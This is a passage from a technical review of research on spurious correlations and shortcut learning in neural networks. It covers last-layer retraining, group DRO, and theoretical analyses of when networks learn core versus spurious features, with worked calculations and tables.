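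The results for text were less favourable. Izmailov and colleagues trained BERT, a widely used language network, on MultiNLI from random weights. After DFR, its worst-group accuracy was 45.4%, compared with 73.8% for the pretrained version and 33% for guessing among the three labels. They also fitted a last layer to predict whether the second sentence contained a negation word, and the network trained from scratch scored 94.9%. It had therefore encoded the spurious feature almost perfectly and the core feature poorly, which looks like the pattern that the 2020 papers predicted. However, its average accuracy on the task was only 59.1%, so it may have failed to learn how sentences relate to each other regardless of the negation words.

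Earlier work had shown that networks trained on ImageNet itself, which also start from random weights, tend to classify by texture when an object's texture and shape point to different classes. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified by shape in 21.4% of such cases. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer on a version of ImageNet with the original textures removed, the share rose to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those altered images gave 81.4%, so retraining the last layer achieved only about a fifth of the increase from full training. Texture is not quite a spurious feature in the sense used here, since it carries real information about the class.

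### What training on the task adds

If pretraining supplied the core feature, decoding should work about equally well before and after a network trains on the task. On Waterbirds the two results are close, and for the strongest networks they are nearly identical. Izmailov and colleagues tested ConvNext Large, a newer convolutional network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet whose classes include many of the Waterbirds species. A new last layer gave 94.0% worst-group accuracy when the rest of the network had not trained on Waterbirds and 94.3% when it had.

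On other datasets, training on the task makes a much larger difference. The table shows worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI when DFR is applied to four pretrained language networks, before and after they are trained on the task.

| Network | Before training on MultiNLI | After |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 37.4% | 73.8% |
| BERT-Large | 34.4% | 76.6% |
| DeBERTa-Base | 58.5% | 82.3% |
| DeBERTa-Large | 61.8% | 84.8% |

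The pretrained BERT networks started close to chance, so ERM on MultiNLI must have made the core feature linearly decodable, even though negation words were available as a shortcut. Pretraining was still essential, since the network trained from scratch failed. Plausibly, pretraining taught the networks things such as word meanings and sentence structure, and ERM used these to learn to compare the two sentences.

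Izmailov and colleagues also used FMOW, a collection of satellite images, because its pictures look very different from those in ImageNet. The network has to recognise 62 types of building or land use. Training on this task improved the decoding of the core feature for every network they tried. FMOW tests something slightly different from Waterbirds, because its groups are world regions of unequal size and the aim is to do well in all of them rather than to ignore the region.

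*Domain-Adjusted Regression* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2022) reached a similar conclusion in a different setting, domain generalisation, where a network trains on several kinds of data and must then work on a kind it has never seen. One of the paper's benchmarks, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same types of object, so a network might train on three of these and be tested on the fourth.

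To find out whether such a network fails because of its representation or its last layer, Rosenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 by ERM on the training domains and froze its representation. They then fitted a new last layer on data from all the domains, including the test domain. They called this "cheating" because no such data would be available for a truly new domain, although they never fitted the layer on the test images. Accuracy was about 10 to 15 points higher than the best existing methods achieved without cheating. It was usually close to the accuracy of a network trained entirely on all the domains, though in a few cases the gap was about five points.

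Rosenfeld and colleagues also considered whether pretraining could explain the result. A large pretrained network might have so many features that a linear classifier on top of it could fit almost any task. In that case, the same cheating classifier should have done well on the pretrained features before ERM. It did not do so reliably, and they concluded that training on the other domains caused the improvement.

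This supports the feature-learning assumption only indirectly. The experiment had no known spurious feature with a measurable ε, and it did not test whether a small balanced set would be enough. Training on several domains may also make a network less likely to learn shortcuts than training on one. Rosenfeld and colleagues also pointed out that a representation can be good enough for the task without corresponding to meaningful features. The same is true of DFR. If a linear classifier gets the label right in all four groups, the bird's type can be computed from the representation, but the network may not contain anything a person would recognise as a bird detector.

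### Do other training methods learn better features?

It would also count against ERM if a method designed to resist spurious features produced a clearly better representation. Group DRO is the natural candidate. It looks for the parameters that minimise the largest value, over the groups g, of

(average loss on group g) + C/√n_g,

where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant that the user chooses. The extra term gives small groups more priority, because a network is more likely to do well on them in training and badly on new examples.

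Izmailov and colleagues compared group DRO and ERM before and after DFR. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy before DFR was 90.6% for group DRO and 68.8% for ERM. After DFR, it was 90.0% for group DRO and 91.1% for ERM. The table shows a similar pattern on the other datasets. A negative number means that ERM was ahead.

| Dataset | Group DRO's lead before DFR (points) | Group DRO's lead after DFR (points) |
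|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 21.8 | −1.1 |
| CelebA | 46.6 | 1.7 |
| MultiNLI | 6.0 | 0.7 |
| CivilComments | 19.4 | −1.5 |
| FMOW | 1.7 | 0.9 |

If anything, the comparison favoured group DRO, because Izmailov and colleagues searched for its best settings and hardly tuned ERM. DFR did not improve the best group DRO networks on most of the datasets, so the last layers of those networks must already have been close to the best possible. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that group DRO succeeds mainly by weighting the features better in the last layer.

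The similar results for ERM and group DRO don't establish whether the spurious feature harmed the representation. Both methods train on the same skewed images, so both could fall short of a network trained without the correlation by about the same amount. They also started from the same ImageNet-pretrained weights, whose features alone allow more than 88% on Waterbirds, leaving little room for either method to do better than the other. CelebA is a better test because those features alone gave only 73.1% there, and the two methods still ended within two points of each other.

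About five passes through the data were enough for ERM to bring decoding close to its best level on every dataset. Further training did not reduce it, even where the network's own worst-group accuracy fell. On Waterbirds, group DRO without early stopping was no better than ERM, with a worst-group accuracy of 68.5%, but DFR raised this to 88.2%. Late in training, the last layer therefore seems to put more weight on the spurious feature, while most of the information about the core feature remains in the network.

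Weight decay also mainly affected the last layer. On CelebA, the network trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before DFR, about five points below the best, but the highest after it. FMOW was the only image dataset where some weight decay seemed to help the representation. Too much weight decay hurt BERT on MultiNLI, where increasing the penalty from 0 to 10 lowered accuracy after DFR from 73.8% to 39.9%.

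Changes to the training images could also hurt. MixUp, which blends pairs of images, reduced accuracy after DFR on FMOW from 42% to 30%. On Waterbirds, erasing random blocks made the bird harder to decode. Izmailov and colleagues suspected that a block often hides the whole bird but rarely the whole background, which would encourage the network to rely on the background.

The choice of network made a bigger difference than any of these methods. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks each on Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 each on FMOW and a set of chest X-rays. On all but the X-rays, worst-group accuracy after DFR tended to rise roughly linearly with average accuracy before it. The best ConvNext reached worst-group accuracies of 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA with only ERM and DFR. There was no clear difference between convolutional networks and vision transformers, the other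 main design for image networks. However, many of the strongest networks had also been pretrained on far more images than the ResNet-50, so these results do not separate the effect of the design from that of features learned in pretraining.

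## 2022–2025: First theorems on when core features are learned

Last-layer retraining worked well on some of the 2022 benchmarks and badly on others, and the experiments produced no rule for predicting which. Theorists looked for one in settings simple enough to analyse, replacing the photographs with vectors drawn from a known distribution and the deep network with one or two layers. Their results depend heavily on these simplifications. Two groups who studied almost the same small network reached seemingly opposite conclusions about whether ERM learns the core feature.

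### Why two noisy predictors beat one

In *Freeze then Train*, Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023) analysed last-layer retraining. In their model, the label y is a real number rather than a class, and each input has a core part and a spurious part. The core part contains a signal u that predicts the label up to a random error, so y = u + e_core. The spurious part contains a signal v that follows the label with its own random error, so v = y + e_spu. The two errors are independent, with variances η_core² and η_spu². In the test data, v = e_spu, so the spurious signal is no longer linked to the label.

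Suppose a predictor puts weight α on u and the remaining 1 − α on v. Its output is

αu + (1 − α)v = y − α·e_core + (1 − α)·e_spu,

so its mean squared error on the training distribution is α²η_core² + (1 − α)²η_spu². This is smallest at

α = η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²).

No other linear predictor does better (Lemma 1 of the paper). Surveyors use the same formula to combine readings from two instruments, giving more weight to the more precise one. The table shows the formula's results for two cases, where the loss is half the mean squared error.

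| | η_core = 1, η_spu = 2 | η_core = 2, η_spu = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best core weight α | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Loss if the prediction is u | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Loss if the prediction is v | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Loss with the best mixture | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Within this model, the lemma explains why training learns both the core and the spurious feature. Whichever feature predicts better, adding a little of the other averages out some of its error. This explanation doesn't require either feature to be simpler than the other.

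### What a new last layer has to undo

A network can fit its training data with a mixture of the core and spurious features, but the mixture makes last-layer retraining harder. Ye and colleagues studied a two-layer linear network, f(x) = xWb. The matrix W turns the d input numbers into a shorter list, which is the representation, and b is the last layer. They trained W and b with squared error, unlimited data and infinitely small gradient steps, then fitted a new b on the test distribution.

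This is interesting only if the representation is much shorter than the input. If it were at least as long, a random W would almost surely lose no information, and a new last layer could recover any linear feature even if W had learned nothing.

In the simplest case the representation is a single number, αu + (1 − α)v. On the test data that number is αu + (1 − α)e_spu, and all a new last layer can do is multiply it by a constant. Restoring u to full size takes a factor of 1/α, which enlarges the noise as well:

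u + ((1 − α)/α)·e_spu.

Since (1 − α)/α equals η_core²/η_spu², the extra noise has variance η_core⁴/η_spu². The best possible predictor has error variance η_core², because nothing in the input predicts e_core at test time. The loss after retraining is therefore 1 + η_core²/η_spu² times the best possible loss. With η_core = 1 and η_spu = 2, the last layer multiplies by 1.25, and the loss is 1.25 times the best possible loss.

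Ye and colleagues proved that the same factor is an upper bound for longer representations, provided the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise. The loss after retraining is at most (1 + η_core²/η_spu²) times the optimum, plus a term that shrinks as 1/t with training time t. The proof also assumes that the core signal varies more than the noise and that the network's overall weights never collapse to zero. After long training, the loss is therefore at most about double the optimum, and it is close to the optimum when the core feature is much less noisy than the spurious one.

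If we swap the noise levels, α falls to 0.2 and the last layer has to scale up by a factor of 5 to restore u. This adds noise of variance 16 to the unavoidable 4, so the loss is five times the optimum. The last layer can do better by scaling up less, which makes its predictions too small but adds less noise. If u has variance 16, for example, the best factor is 2.5 and the loss is three times the optimum.

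For this regime, Ye and colleagues proved that after long training, the loss is at least 1 + q·η_core²/(2η_spu²) times the optimum, where q is at most 1 and depends on how much the core signal varies and how strongly the trained W responds to it. With η_core = 2 and η_spu = 1, this lower bound is at most 3 times the optimum, but the actual loss can be higher. The representation still contains the core feature, and a linear layer can still extract some of it, but the spurious feature has made it much harder to extract.

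### Training that made pretrained features worse

Ye and colleagues tested this on the MNIST-CIFAR version of Dominoes, where the photograph is the core half and the digit is the spurious one. They flipped the labels of a chosen fraction of the photographs and a chosen fraction of the digits, then joined photographs and digits whose labels agreed, whether or not those labels were right. This let them set how often the training label was wrong for each half, from 0% to 20%. In the theorems, the noise is a random error added to a number, so the experiment tests the idea rather than the formula. They fitted a new last layer to a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet twice, once on its original features and once on its features after ERM on the Dominoes images. They measured accuracy on images with correct labels.

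Where the photographs were less noisy than the digits, ERM improved the accuracy of the new last layer by 6.7 points. As the photographs became noisier or the digits cleaner, the gain shrank and then became a loss of up to 12 points. When accuracy fell, training on the task had made a core feature from ImageNet harder to decode. Wrong labels can damage features even without a shortcut, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the result also changed when only the noise in the digits did.

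The Waterbirds version of the experiment is less conclusive. The background does not match the label in 5% of the training images, and Ye and colleagues flipped labels so that the bird did not match in up to 10%. With no flipped labels, ERM raised worst-group accuracy after retraining by 1.8 points. With 10% mismatched birds, ERM lowered it by 5.5 points. It was already lowering accuracy at 6%, just above the background's noise level and close to where the theory predicts the change. But the background noise stayed fixed throughout, so the mislabelled birds alone might have caused the decline. On CelebA, where the researchers discarded images until the spurious noise was about 6%, ERM still helped slightly when the core noise was 10%.

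Their remedy, Freeze then Train, compresses the pretrained representation to its main directions of variation, freezes these so that training on the labels cannot change them, and trains a second set of features by ERM alongside them. In the linear model, this reaches the best possible loss for almost any noise levels if it freezes enough directions. On Waterbirds with 10% core noise, worst-group accuracy was 92.4%, compared with 87.6% for ERM, with a new last layer in both cases. These figures use two groups, one for each background, so they are not comparable with the usual four-group results. However, the frozen features alone gave 93.1%, so the gain came from preserving features from ImageNet. Ye and colleagues acknowledged that the compression step would not work on a network with random weights.

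The theory also suggests why decoding became worse on ColorMNIST as the correlation got stronger. A smaller ε means a less noisy spurious feature, which lowers α. This explanation requires the core feature to be noisy too, but the ColorMNIST digits had correct labels, so the noise would have to come from the network recognizing the digits imperfectly, which the linear model doesn't describe.

### A shortcut beside a perfect core feature

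In the ordinary Waterbirds dataset, the bird always determines the label. Ye and colleagues take its core noise to be zero, and their formula then gives α = 1, so the best predictor ignores the background. Trained networks still rely on the background. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, showed how the logistic loss can produce this reliance when training data are finite, even if the core feature is noiseless.

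Puli and colleagues trained a linear classifier on inputs with three parts. One coordinate was the label itself, representing a perfectly visible bird. Another was the background, which was +B or −B and had the wrong sign for the label with probability ε. The rest were random noise. With B = 10, ε = 0.1, 300 coordinates and 1,000 training examples, the classifier fitted every training example, and its loss fell to about 10⁻⁹. On new examples, its accuracy was about 90% when the background matched the label (the majority) and about 30% when it didn't (the minority). When they reversed the background's relationship to the label, overall accuracy was below 40%.

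This happens because, when a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, long training by gradient descent on the logistic loss turns its weights towards the max-margin solution. Of all the weights that give every example a margin of at least 1, this solution has the smallest sum of squares. A classifier that uses only the bird needs a weight of 1, so its sum of squares is 1, but a classifier that ignores the bird can have a smaller sum.

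Consider a dataset of 3,000 training examples, ten of them minority examples, with B = 10 and 2,000 noise coordinates. A background weight of 0.25 contributes 2.5 to each majority margin and −2.5 to each minority margin. The model can still classify the ten minority examples correctly if its noise weights are 0.0025 times the sum of their noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. In 2,000 dimensions, the dot product of a noise vector with itself is about 2,000, while its dot product with an unrelated one averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 45. The noise weights therefore raise the margins of those ten examples by about 5 and barely affect the others.

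| | Majority training examples | Minority training examples | New minority examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | +2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Noise | 0 ± 0.35 | +5 ± 0.37 | 0 ± 0.35 |
| Margin | 2.5 ± 0.35 | 2.5 ± 0.37 | −2.5 ± 0.35 |

For most draws of the noise, every training margin is above 1, and the squared weights sum to only 0.19. The classifier has memorised the ten exceptions but gets practically every new minority example wrong.

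The max-margin solution may mix all three ingredients, so comparing it with a bird-only classifier does not show which one it relies on most. Puli and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the background contributes more to the solution's score than the bird does if the minority is under a tenth of the training set, there are sufficiently more coordinates than minority examples, and B is large enough. Accuracy on new minority examples is then at most 50%. The theorem does not give its constants, so it may not cover the 300-coordinate experiment, but that experiment shows the same failure.

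This is the trade-off in the memorisation account of Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, but here it appears in ordinary training and with fewer weights than examples. The four-point argument against using the background does not hold here, because a classifier with noise coordinates can restore the minority margins by memorising.

Puli and colleagues then considered training for equal margins instead of large ones. With more examples than coordinates, a classifier that gives every training example exactly the same margin must put all its weight on the bird. They designed loss functions that penalise margins for being too large as well as too small, and these reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and text tasks. In the linear analysis, though, the bird is one of the inputs from the beginning, so the theorem explains why a classifier would underuse a core feature it already has.

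### Two convolutional networks with opposite results

In 2023, two groups analyzed small networks with a trained first layer. Deng, Yang and colleagues concluded in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* that ERM almost fails to learn the core feature. Chen, Huang and colleagues concluded in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that ERM learns both the core and spurious features, and they proposed that this is why last-layer retraining works.

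The set-ups are similar. Each input consists of a few patches, like the tiles of an image. The core feature is a fixed direction whose sign matches the label, and the spurious feature is another direction whose sign usually does. The rest of the input is noise. The network applies a set of filters to every patch, passes each result through an activation function and adds up the outputs. Both groups used the logistic loss and tracked how each filter aligned with each feature, measured by the inner product of the filter's weights and the feature's direction.

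Deng and colleagues made the core feature perfectly reliable but much weaker than the spurious one, whereas Chen and colleagues made the two equally strong but the core feature less reliable than the spurious one. In Chen and colleagues' main example, the core feature is wrong 25% of the time, while the spurious feature is wrong 10% of the time in one part of the training data and 20% in the other. They also followed training until the alignments were settling, while Deng and colleagues followed only an early stretch. Deng and colleagues cubed each filter's output, but Chen and colleagues left it unchanged in their main theorem.

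The activation function matters most. Let w be a filter's alignment with a feature of strength β. If the activation is the identity, the filter's response is βw. Its slope with respect to w is β, however small w is, so the core and spurious features both grow steadily from the first step. If the activation is a cube, the response is β³w³ and its slope is 3β³w², so a feature with a small alignment barely grows, and one that gets ahead grows faster and faster.

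We can apply both growth rules to both kinds of data to separate the effect of the activation from the other differences. Each entry in the table is the core alignment when the spurious alignment reaches 1. Both alignments start at 0.01, and the gradient weights stay at their starting values.

| Data | Output unchanged | Output cubed |
|---|---|---|
| Core always right but half as strong; spurious wrong 5% of the time | 0.56 | 0.012 |
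| Equal strength; core wrong 25% of the time, spurious wrong 15% | 0.72 | 0.034 |

Changing the data has much less effect than changing the activation. With a cubic activation, the network has barely begun to learn the core feature when its learning of the spurious one speeds up, even on data like that of Chen and colleagues.

The calculation assumes that the two features sit in separate patches, as in the model of Deng and colleagues. Chen and colleagues put both in one patch. Cubing a filter's response to that patch gives terms that multiply the two alignments together, so a growing spurious alignment would also increase the core alignment. The outcome can therefore depend on whether the two features share a patch.

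Deng and colleagues' theorem also covers only the early part of training, up to the point where the spurious alignment has become large and the core alignment is still about the size of its random starting value. At that point, the network predicts from the spurious feature alone, and its worst-group accuracy is zero. In their simulation with ε = 0.02, ERM ended with a worst-group accuracy of 0%. When they made the core feature stronger than the spurious one and left ε unchanged, ERM learned the core feature.

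A rough calculation suggests that once the network makes the best use of the spurious feature at ε = 0.05, the average push towards the core feature is about a fifth of what it was at the start. In the upper cubed example in the table, the core alignment would then take about 33 times as long to take off as the spurious one did. This delay is finite, which agrees with the experiments in which networks trained for longer did encode the core feature. However, the calculation ignores the noise patches. If the network memorises the minority examples from their noise during that time, the push disappears and the core alignment may never take off.

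Chen and colleagues proved that alignment with both the core and the spurious feature grows and converges, and that the spurious alignment grows faster at every step. But their theorem has a different gap. With an identity activation, every filter receives the same update, apart from a sign and the effect of the noise, so training adds only a single mixture of the two features to the representation.

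In the example, the logistic loss is lowest when the mixture is about 1.10·b + 1.73·a, where b is the core feature and a the spurious one, both ±1. When b is +1, the mixture is 2.83 or −0.63. When b is −1, it is 0.63 or −2.83. No threshold on this number separates the two core values, and rescaling it does not help. A new last layer could still use small differences between the filters, but those come from the random starting weights, not from training. The theorem thus shows that the core feature influences the trained network, but not that the feature is linearly decodable, as the feature-learning assumption requires.

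Chen and colleagues also studied IRMv1, a training penalty meant to favour features that relate to the label in the same way in every training environment. They proved that a network trained from scratch with a strong enough IRMv1 penalty learns almost nothing about either feature. In their experiments, such penalties worked better after longer ERM training, so they seem to depend on features that ERM has already found. This fits Izmailov and colleagues' finding that group DRO did little better than ERM once both had a new last layer.

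### Regularisation and the number of parameters

Both convolutional analyses leave out the penalty on large weights that most practitioners use. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) worked out its effect for linear regression in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*. In their model, the label depends only on the core part of the input, plus random noise, and the spurious part is correlated with the core part. To measure reliance on the spurious part, they replaced an input's core part with one from an unrelated example and computed the covariance between the new output and the original label. Any covariance that remains must come from the spurious part.

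Without a penalty, and with enough data for a unique solution, this covariance is zero on average. This is because the fitted weights differ from the true ones only through label noise, and the resulting error is not systematically related to the background.

This result is compatible with that of Ye and colleagues, in which a model keeps weight on the spurious feature even with unlimited data, because the two papers make different assumptions about that feature. In Ye and colleagues' setup, the spurious feature follows the label, including the part of the label that the core feature cannot predict, so it carries extra information. In Bombari and Mondelli's setup, it adds no information about the label once the core feature is known.

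A penalty on squared weights changes this, because dividing a weight between two correlated inputs reduces the penalty. Two weights of 0.5 have squares that add up to 0.5, while a single weight of 1 has a square of 1. Suppose the core feature and the background are each ±1 and disagree 5% of the time, so their correlation is 0.9. If the true label equals the core feature and data are unlimited, regression with a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights gives the following solutions.

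| λ | Weight on the core feature | Weight on the background |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

Bombari and Mondelli derived a formula for the general case, in which the number of examples is proportional to the number of input coordinates. Limited data acts like an additional penalty. They proved that the λ with the lowest ordinary test loss lies in a range where reliance on the spurious part is positive and still increasing with λ. Tuning the penalty for accuracy on data like the training set therefore produces a model that relies partly on the background. They also used the formula to link a spurious feature's simplicity to how much it varies along its most prominent direction, which suggests one meaning of "simple" for high-dimensional data.

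To study the effect of the number of parameters, they used a random features model, a network whose first layer stays at its random starting weights while the last layer is trained. They showed that it makes the same predictions as linear regression with an effective penalty that depends on the number of random features. The size of a network can thus change how much it relies on a spurious feature even if the explicit penalty stays the same.

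### Why fixed features cannot settle the question

A random features network shows the limit of this approach, because its representation is the same before and after training. If a new last layer can decode the core feature after training, it could have done so before, so ERM is not why the feature is decodable. Such a model can show how much weight the last layer gives to each feature, but it can't test the feature-learning assumption, which is about how training changes the earlier layers.

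The same objection applies to the theorem behind gradient starvation and to other linearised analyses, where the features stay fixed because the network is very wide or the training very short. Chen and colleagues used such an approximation to extend their result to other activation functions. They cited Hu and colleagues' theorem that a wide two-layer network trained with squared error stays close to a linear model early in training. The extension therefore does not cover later training, when the network might learn features that no linear model has.

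Training does change the representation in the two-layer linear network of Ye and colleagues. But each number in that representation is a weighted sum of the inputs, so training cannot make a feature linearly decodable unless it already was in the input. It can only preserve a core feature or make it harder to decode, as in the Dominoes experiment. By contrast, training BERT on MultiNLI did something close to making an undecodable feature decodable, since BERT's pretrained features had allowed little better than guessing.

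XOR is the simplest feature that a network has to compute from its inputs. When the two inputs are independent, each agrees with the label exactly half the time, and every weighted sum of them has zero correlation with the label. A network can decode the label linearly only after a nonlinear layer has combined the inputs. Deng and colleagues train a cubic network with such a layer, but the core feature in their data is still a fixed direction in the input. Their theorem therefore covers how fast a filter aligns with that direction, but not whether the network can compute a new feature. Later theorems cover core features that a network has to compute, including XOR.

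## 2024–2026: How complexity and correlation strength shape what is learned

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) studied core features that a network has to compute by combining several inputs. Their datasets let them set the difficulty of the core and spurious features separately. With unlimited examples, including some minority examples, a simple spurious feature delayed the learning of the core feature but did not prevent it. With limited examples, some networks never learned the core feature well.

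### Parities and staircases

Each input in these datasets is a list of n numbers, all +1 or −1. The core feature is a function of c of these numbers, and its value is the label. The spurious feature is a function of s other numbers. The remaining numbers are irrelevant. To generate an example, Qiu and colleagues first decide at random whether the two features will agree, with probability 1 − ε, and then draw an input uniformly from all those that fit the decision. (They write λ for 1 − ε.)

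They used two types of function. One is the parity, which is the product of its inputs. Its degree is the number of inputs, so XOR is the parity of degree two. Flipping any one input flips the answer, so someone who knew nine of the ten inputs to a parity of degree ten could still only guess its value.

A staircase of degree d starts from the sum

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x_d.

The label is +1 if the sum is zero or more, and −1 otherwise. When the inputs are random, the products in the sum behave like d independent coin flips, and the label is their majority vote. In a staircase of degree seven, x₁ alone agrees with the label 66% of the time. Once a network has learned x₁, it can find x₁x₂ more easily, and it can continue this way one product at a time.

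Qiu and colleagues define a feature's complexity by how much computation gradient-based training needs to learn it. This computation grows exponentially with degree for parities, but only polynomially for staircases. Shah and colleagues instead defined complexity by the number of linear pieces in a decision boundary.

### A simple spurious feature delays the core feature

In the main experiments, Qiu and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons. They used SGD on batches of 64 newly drawn examples, so memorising individual examples did not help. They recorded how long training took to reach a core correlation of 0.95, where core correlation is 2 × accuracy − 1 on group-balanced data (so 0.95 means 97.5% accuracy).

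Simpler spurious features caused longer delays, but even a spurious feature nearly as complex as the core one slowed learning noticeably. Training time changed little with the strength of the correlation until ε fell to about 0.2, then rose steeply as ε fell further. But even at ε = 0.01, the network eventually fitted the core feature perfectly.

By contrast, networks trained on the noisy slab data of Shah and colleagues ignored the complex features at ε = 0.05. Those networks had a fixed training set, which they could partly memorise. When Qiu and colleagues used a fixed set of 20,000 examples for their parity task, many runs also ended with a low core correlation, and the outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights.

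They found a similar effect of complexity in Dominoes images whose core half showed a car or truck, with ε = 0.05. The spurious half showed a zero or one, a seven or nine, or a dress or coat, from easiest to hardest. Harder spurious halves reduced final performance less. Networks pretrained on ImageNet were much less sensitive to both the choice of spurious half and ε, perhaps because they already had features for recognising vehicles.

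### Why the simpler parity comes first

No single input is correlated with a parity, so the first useful gradient comes from how a ReLU neuron switches on and off. Such a neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. If all its weights are equal, it is on when most of its inputs are +1, and this majority vote is slightly correlated with products of several inputs.

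Write ξ_k for the correlation between the majority vote of n inputs and the product of k of them, where n and k are odd. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) had used these correlations to analyse how SGD learns a single parity. Qiu and colleagues adapted the analysis to two parities of even degree. For each type of input, they calculated how much its gradient at the start of training differs from that of an irrelevant input. With all weights equal, the sizes of these gaps are

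- ½(1 − 2ε)·|ξ_(s−1) − ξ_(s+1)| for a spurious input,
- ½·|ξ_(c−1) − ξ_(c+1)| for a core input.

The degree falls by one because the gradient for an input's weight contains the label multiplied by that input. Multiplying a parity by one of its own inputs removes that input from the product, since its square is 1, whereas multiplying by an irrelevant input adds a factor.

The correlations shrink quickly as k grows, so the lower-degree parity has the larger gap unless ε is close to one half. For example, suppose n = 21, the spurious parity has degree four and the core parity has degree ten. At ε = 0.1, the formulas give a gap about 16 times as large for the spurious inputs as for the core inputs. The core gap is larger only when ε is above about 0.48.

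Qiu and colleagues use this gap to prove a theorem about a modified training procedure, which takes one large gradient step on the first layer, sets the weights with below-average gradients to zero, freezes that layer and then trains the last layer. A wide enough network trained this way learns the spurious parity from a number of examples that grows roughly as n to a power proportional to s. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that the paper characterises the gradients under layer-by-layer training but does not analyse the test error from start to finish. It also does not prove that the network goes on to learn the core parity.

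### How much slower the core feature grows

Suppose the network has learned only the spurious feature, so its score is γ times that feature's value. As in the earlier calculation with ready-made features, the average loss is then smallest at γ = log((1 − ε)/ε), where σ(γ) = 1 − ε. Each majority example has a gradient weight of 1 − σ(γ) = ε, and each minority example has a gradient weight of 1 − σ(−γ) = 1 − ε. Multiplying by the size of each group gives

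- (1 − ε)·ε for the majority,
- ε·(1 − ε) for the minority.

The two totals are equal, so the average gradient reaching the rest of the network has the same direction as it would on group-balanced data but is smaller. Its total weight is 2ε(1 − ε), compared with ½ at the start of training without a spurious correlation. The push towards the core feature is therefore 4ε(1 − ε) times as strong as it would be without the correlation.

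| ε | Margin from the spurious feature alone | Core gradient multiplied by | Time for the same initial progress multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 0.05 | 2.94 | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.04 | 25 |

The lemma of Qiu and colleagues thus extends the earlier calculation to a core feature that the network still has to compute.

The lemma also suggests why simpler spurious features cause longer delays. The network learns them sooner, so the core gradient is reduced for more of training.

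Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the steep rise in training time below ε = 0.2. The first is that the spurious gradient overtakes the core gradient only when the correlation is strong enough. But by the formulas above, that crossover is near ε = 0.48 for degrees four and ten, so it cannot explain a change near 0.2. The second is that gradient descent finds it harder to unlearn the spurious neurons when the correlation is strong. The last column of the table suggests a simpler explanation, since the delay is small at ε = 0.2 and grows rapidly as ε falls further, without any separate threshold.

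The same factor affects how much data training needs. The random variation in the core gradient shrinks more slowly than its average, so a rough calculation suggests that estimating the gradient equally well takes 1/(4ε(1 − ε)) times as many examples, or about 25 times as many at ε = 0.01. This may partly explain why networks in the experiments recovered with unlimited examples but often failed with a fixed set.

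### Why the spurious feature remains

Once the network has learned both features, its score is γ_c times the core feature plus γ_s times the spurious one. A majority example then has a margin of γ_c + γ_s, and a minority example has a margin of γ_c − γ_s. The average loss is

−(1 − ε)·log σ(γ_c + γ_s) − ε·log σ(γ_c − γ_s).

For a fixed core margin γ_c, the best spurious margin γ_s satisfies

(1 − ε)/(1 + e^(γ_c + γ_s)) = ε/(1 + e^(γ_c − γ_s)).

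At γ_c = 0, the solution is log((1 − ε)/ε), as before. When γ_c is large, the 1 in each denominator becomes negligible and the condition simplifies to (1 − ε)·e^(−γ_s) = ε·e^(γ_s). The solution is then

γ_s = ½·log((1 − ε)/ε).

Qiu and colleagues' loss function does not support their statement that the best spurious margin tends to zero as the core margin grows without limit. The following values come from solving the condition above and do not appear in their paper.

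| ε | Best γ_s at γ_c = 0 | At γ_c = 2 | At γ_c = 4 | Limit for large γ_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 1.28 | 1.12 | 1.10 |
| 0.05 | 2.94 | 1.75 | 1.51 | 1.47 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 2.92 | 2.39 | 2.30 |

The spurious margin falls by half and then levels off, tending to zero only relative to the core margin. The value at which it levels off is the background weight that appeared in the statistical skew of Nagarajan and colleagues. Qiu and colleagues attribute the remaining spurious margin to stopping training after a finite time, but longer training would not remove it.

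A network can keep the spurious feature and still classify every example correctly. In this idealised model, it gets minority examples right once the core margin γ_c exceeds γ_s. If γ_s stays at its best value, this happens when γ_c reaches about 1.8 for ε = 0.05 and 2.6 for ε = 0.01. Before that point, the network gets every minority example wrong, so retraining the last layer can help most then. This fits Qiu and colleagues' finding that last-layer retraining helps most early in training.

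The slow-down also eases as the core margin grows. At equal core margins, the ratio of the core gradient with the spurious correlation to the core gradient without it starts at 4ε(1 − ε) and rises towards the square root of that value. For ε = 0.05, it rises from 0.19 towards 0.44.

In the experiments, the spurious feature remained easy to decode after long training when the correlation was strong, even with regularisation. At ε of about 0.4, it became harder to decode as the network learned the core feature. The best spurious margin at that ε is only 0.20, so the network gains very little from keeping the spurious feature.

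The choice of optimiser also affects which features a network uses. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares SGD with Adam, a widely used alternative that adapts the step size for each parameter. In its experiment, a three-layer network learned core and spurious staircases. With Adam, the network made more use of the core feature and reduced or forgot the spurious one, whereas with SGD it relied heavily on the spurious feature. The persistence that Qiu and colleagues observed in their SGD experiments may therefore be weaker with other optimisers.

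### Separate neurons for the two features

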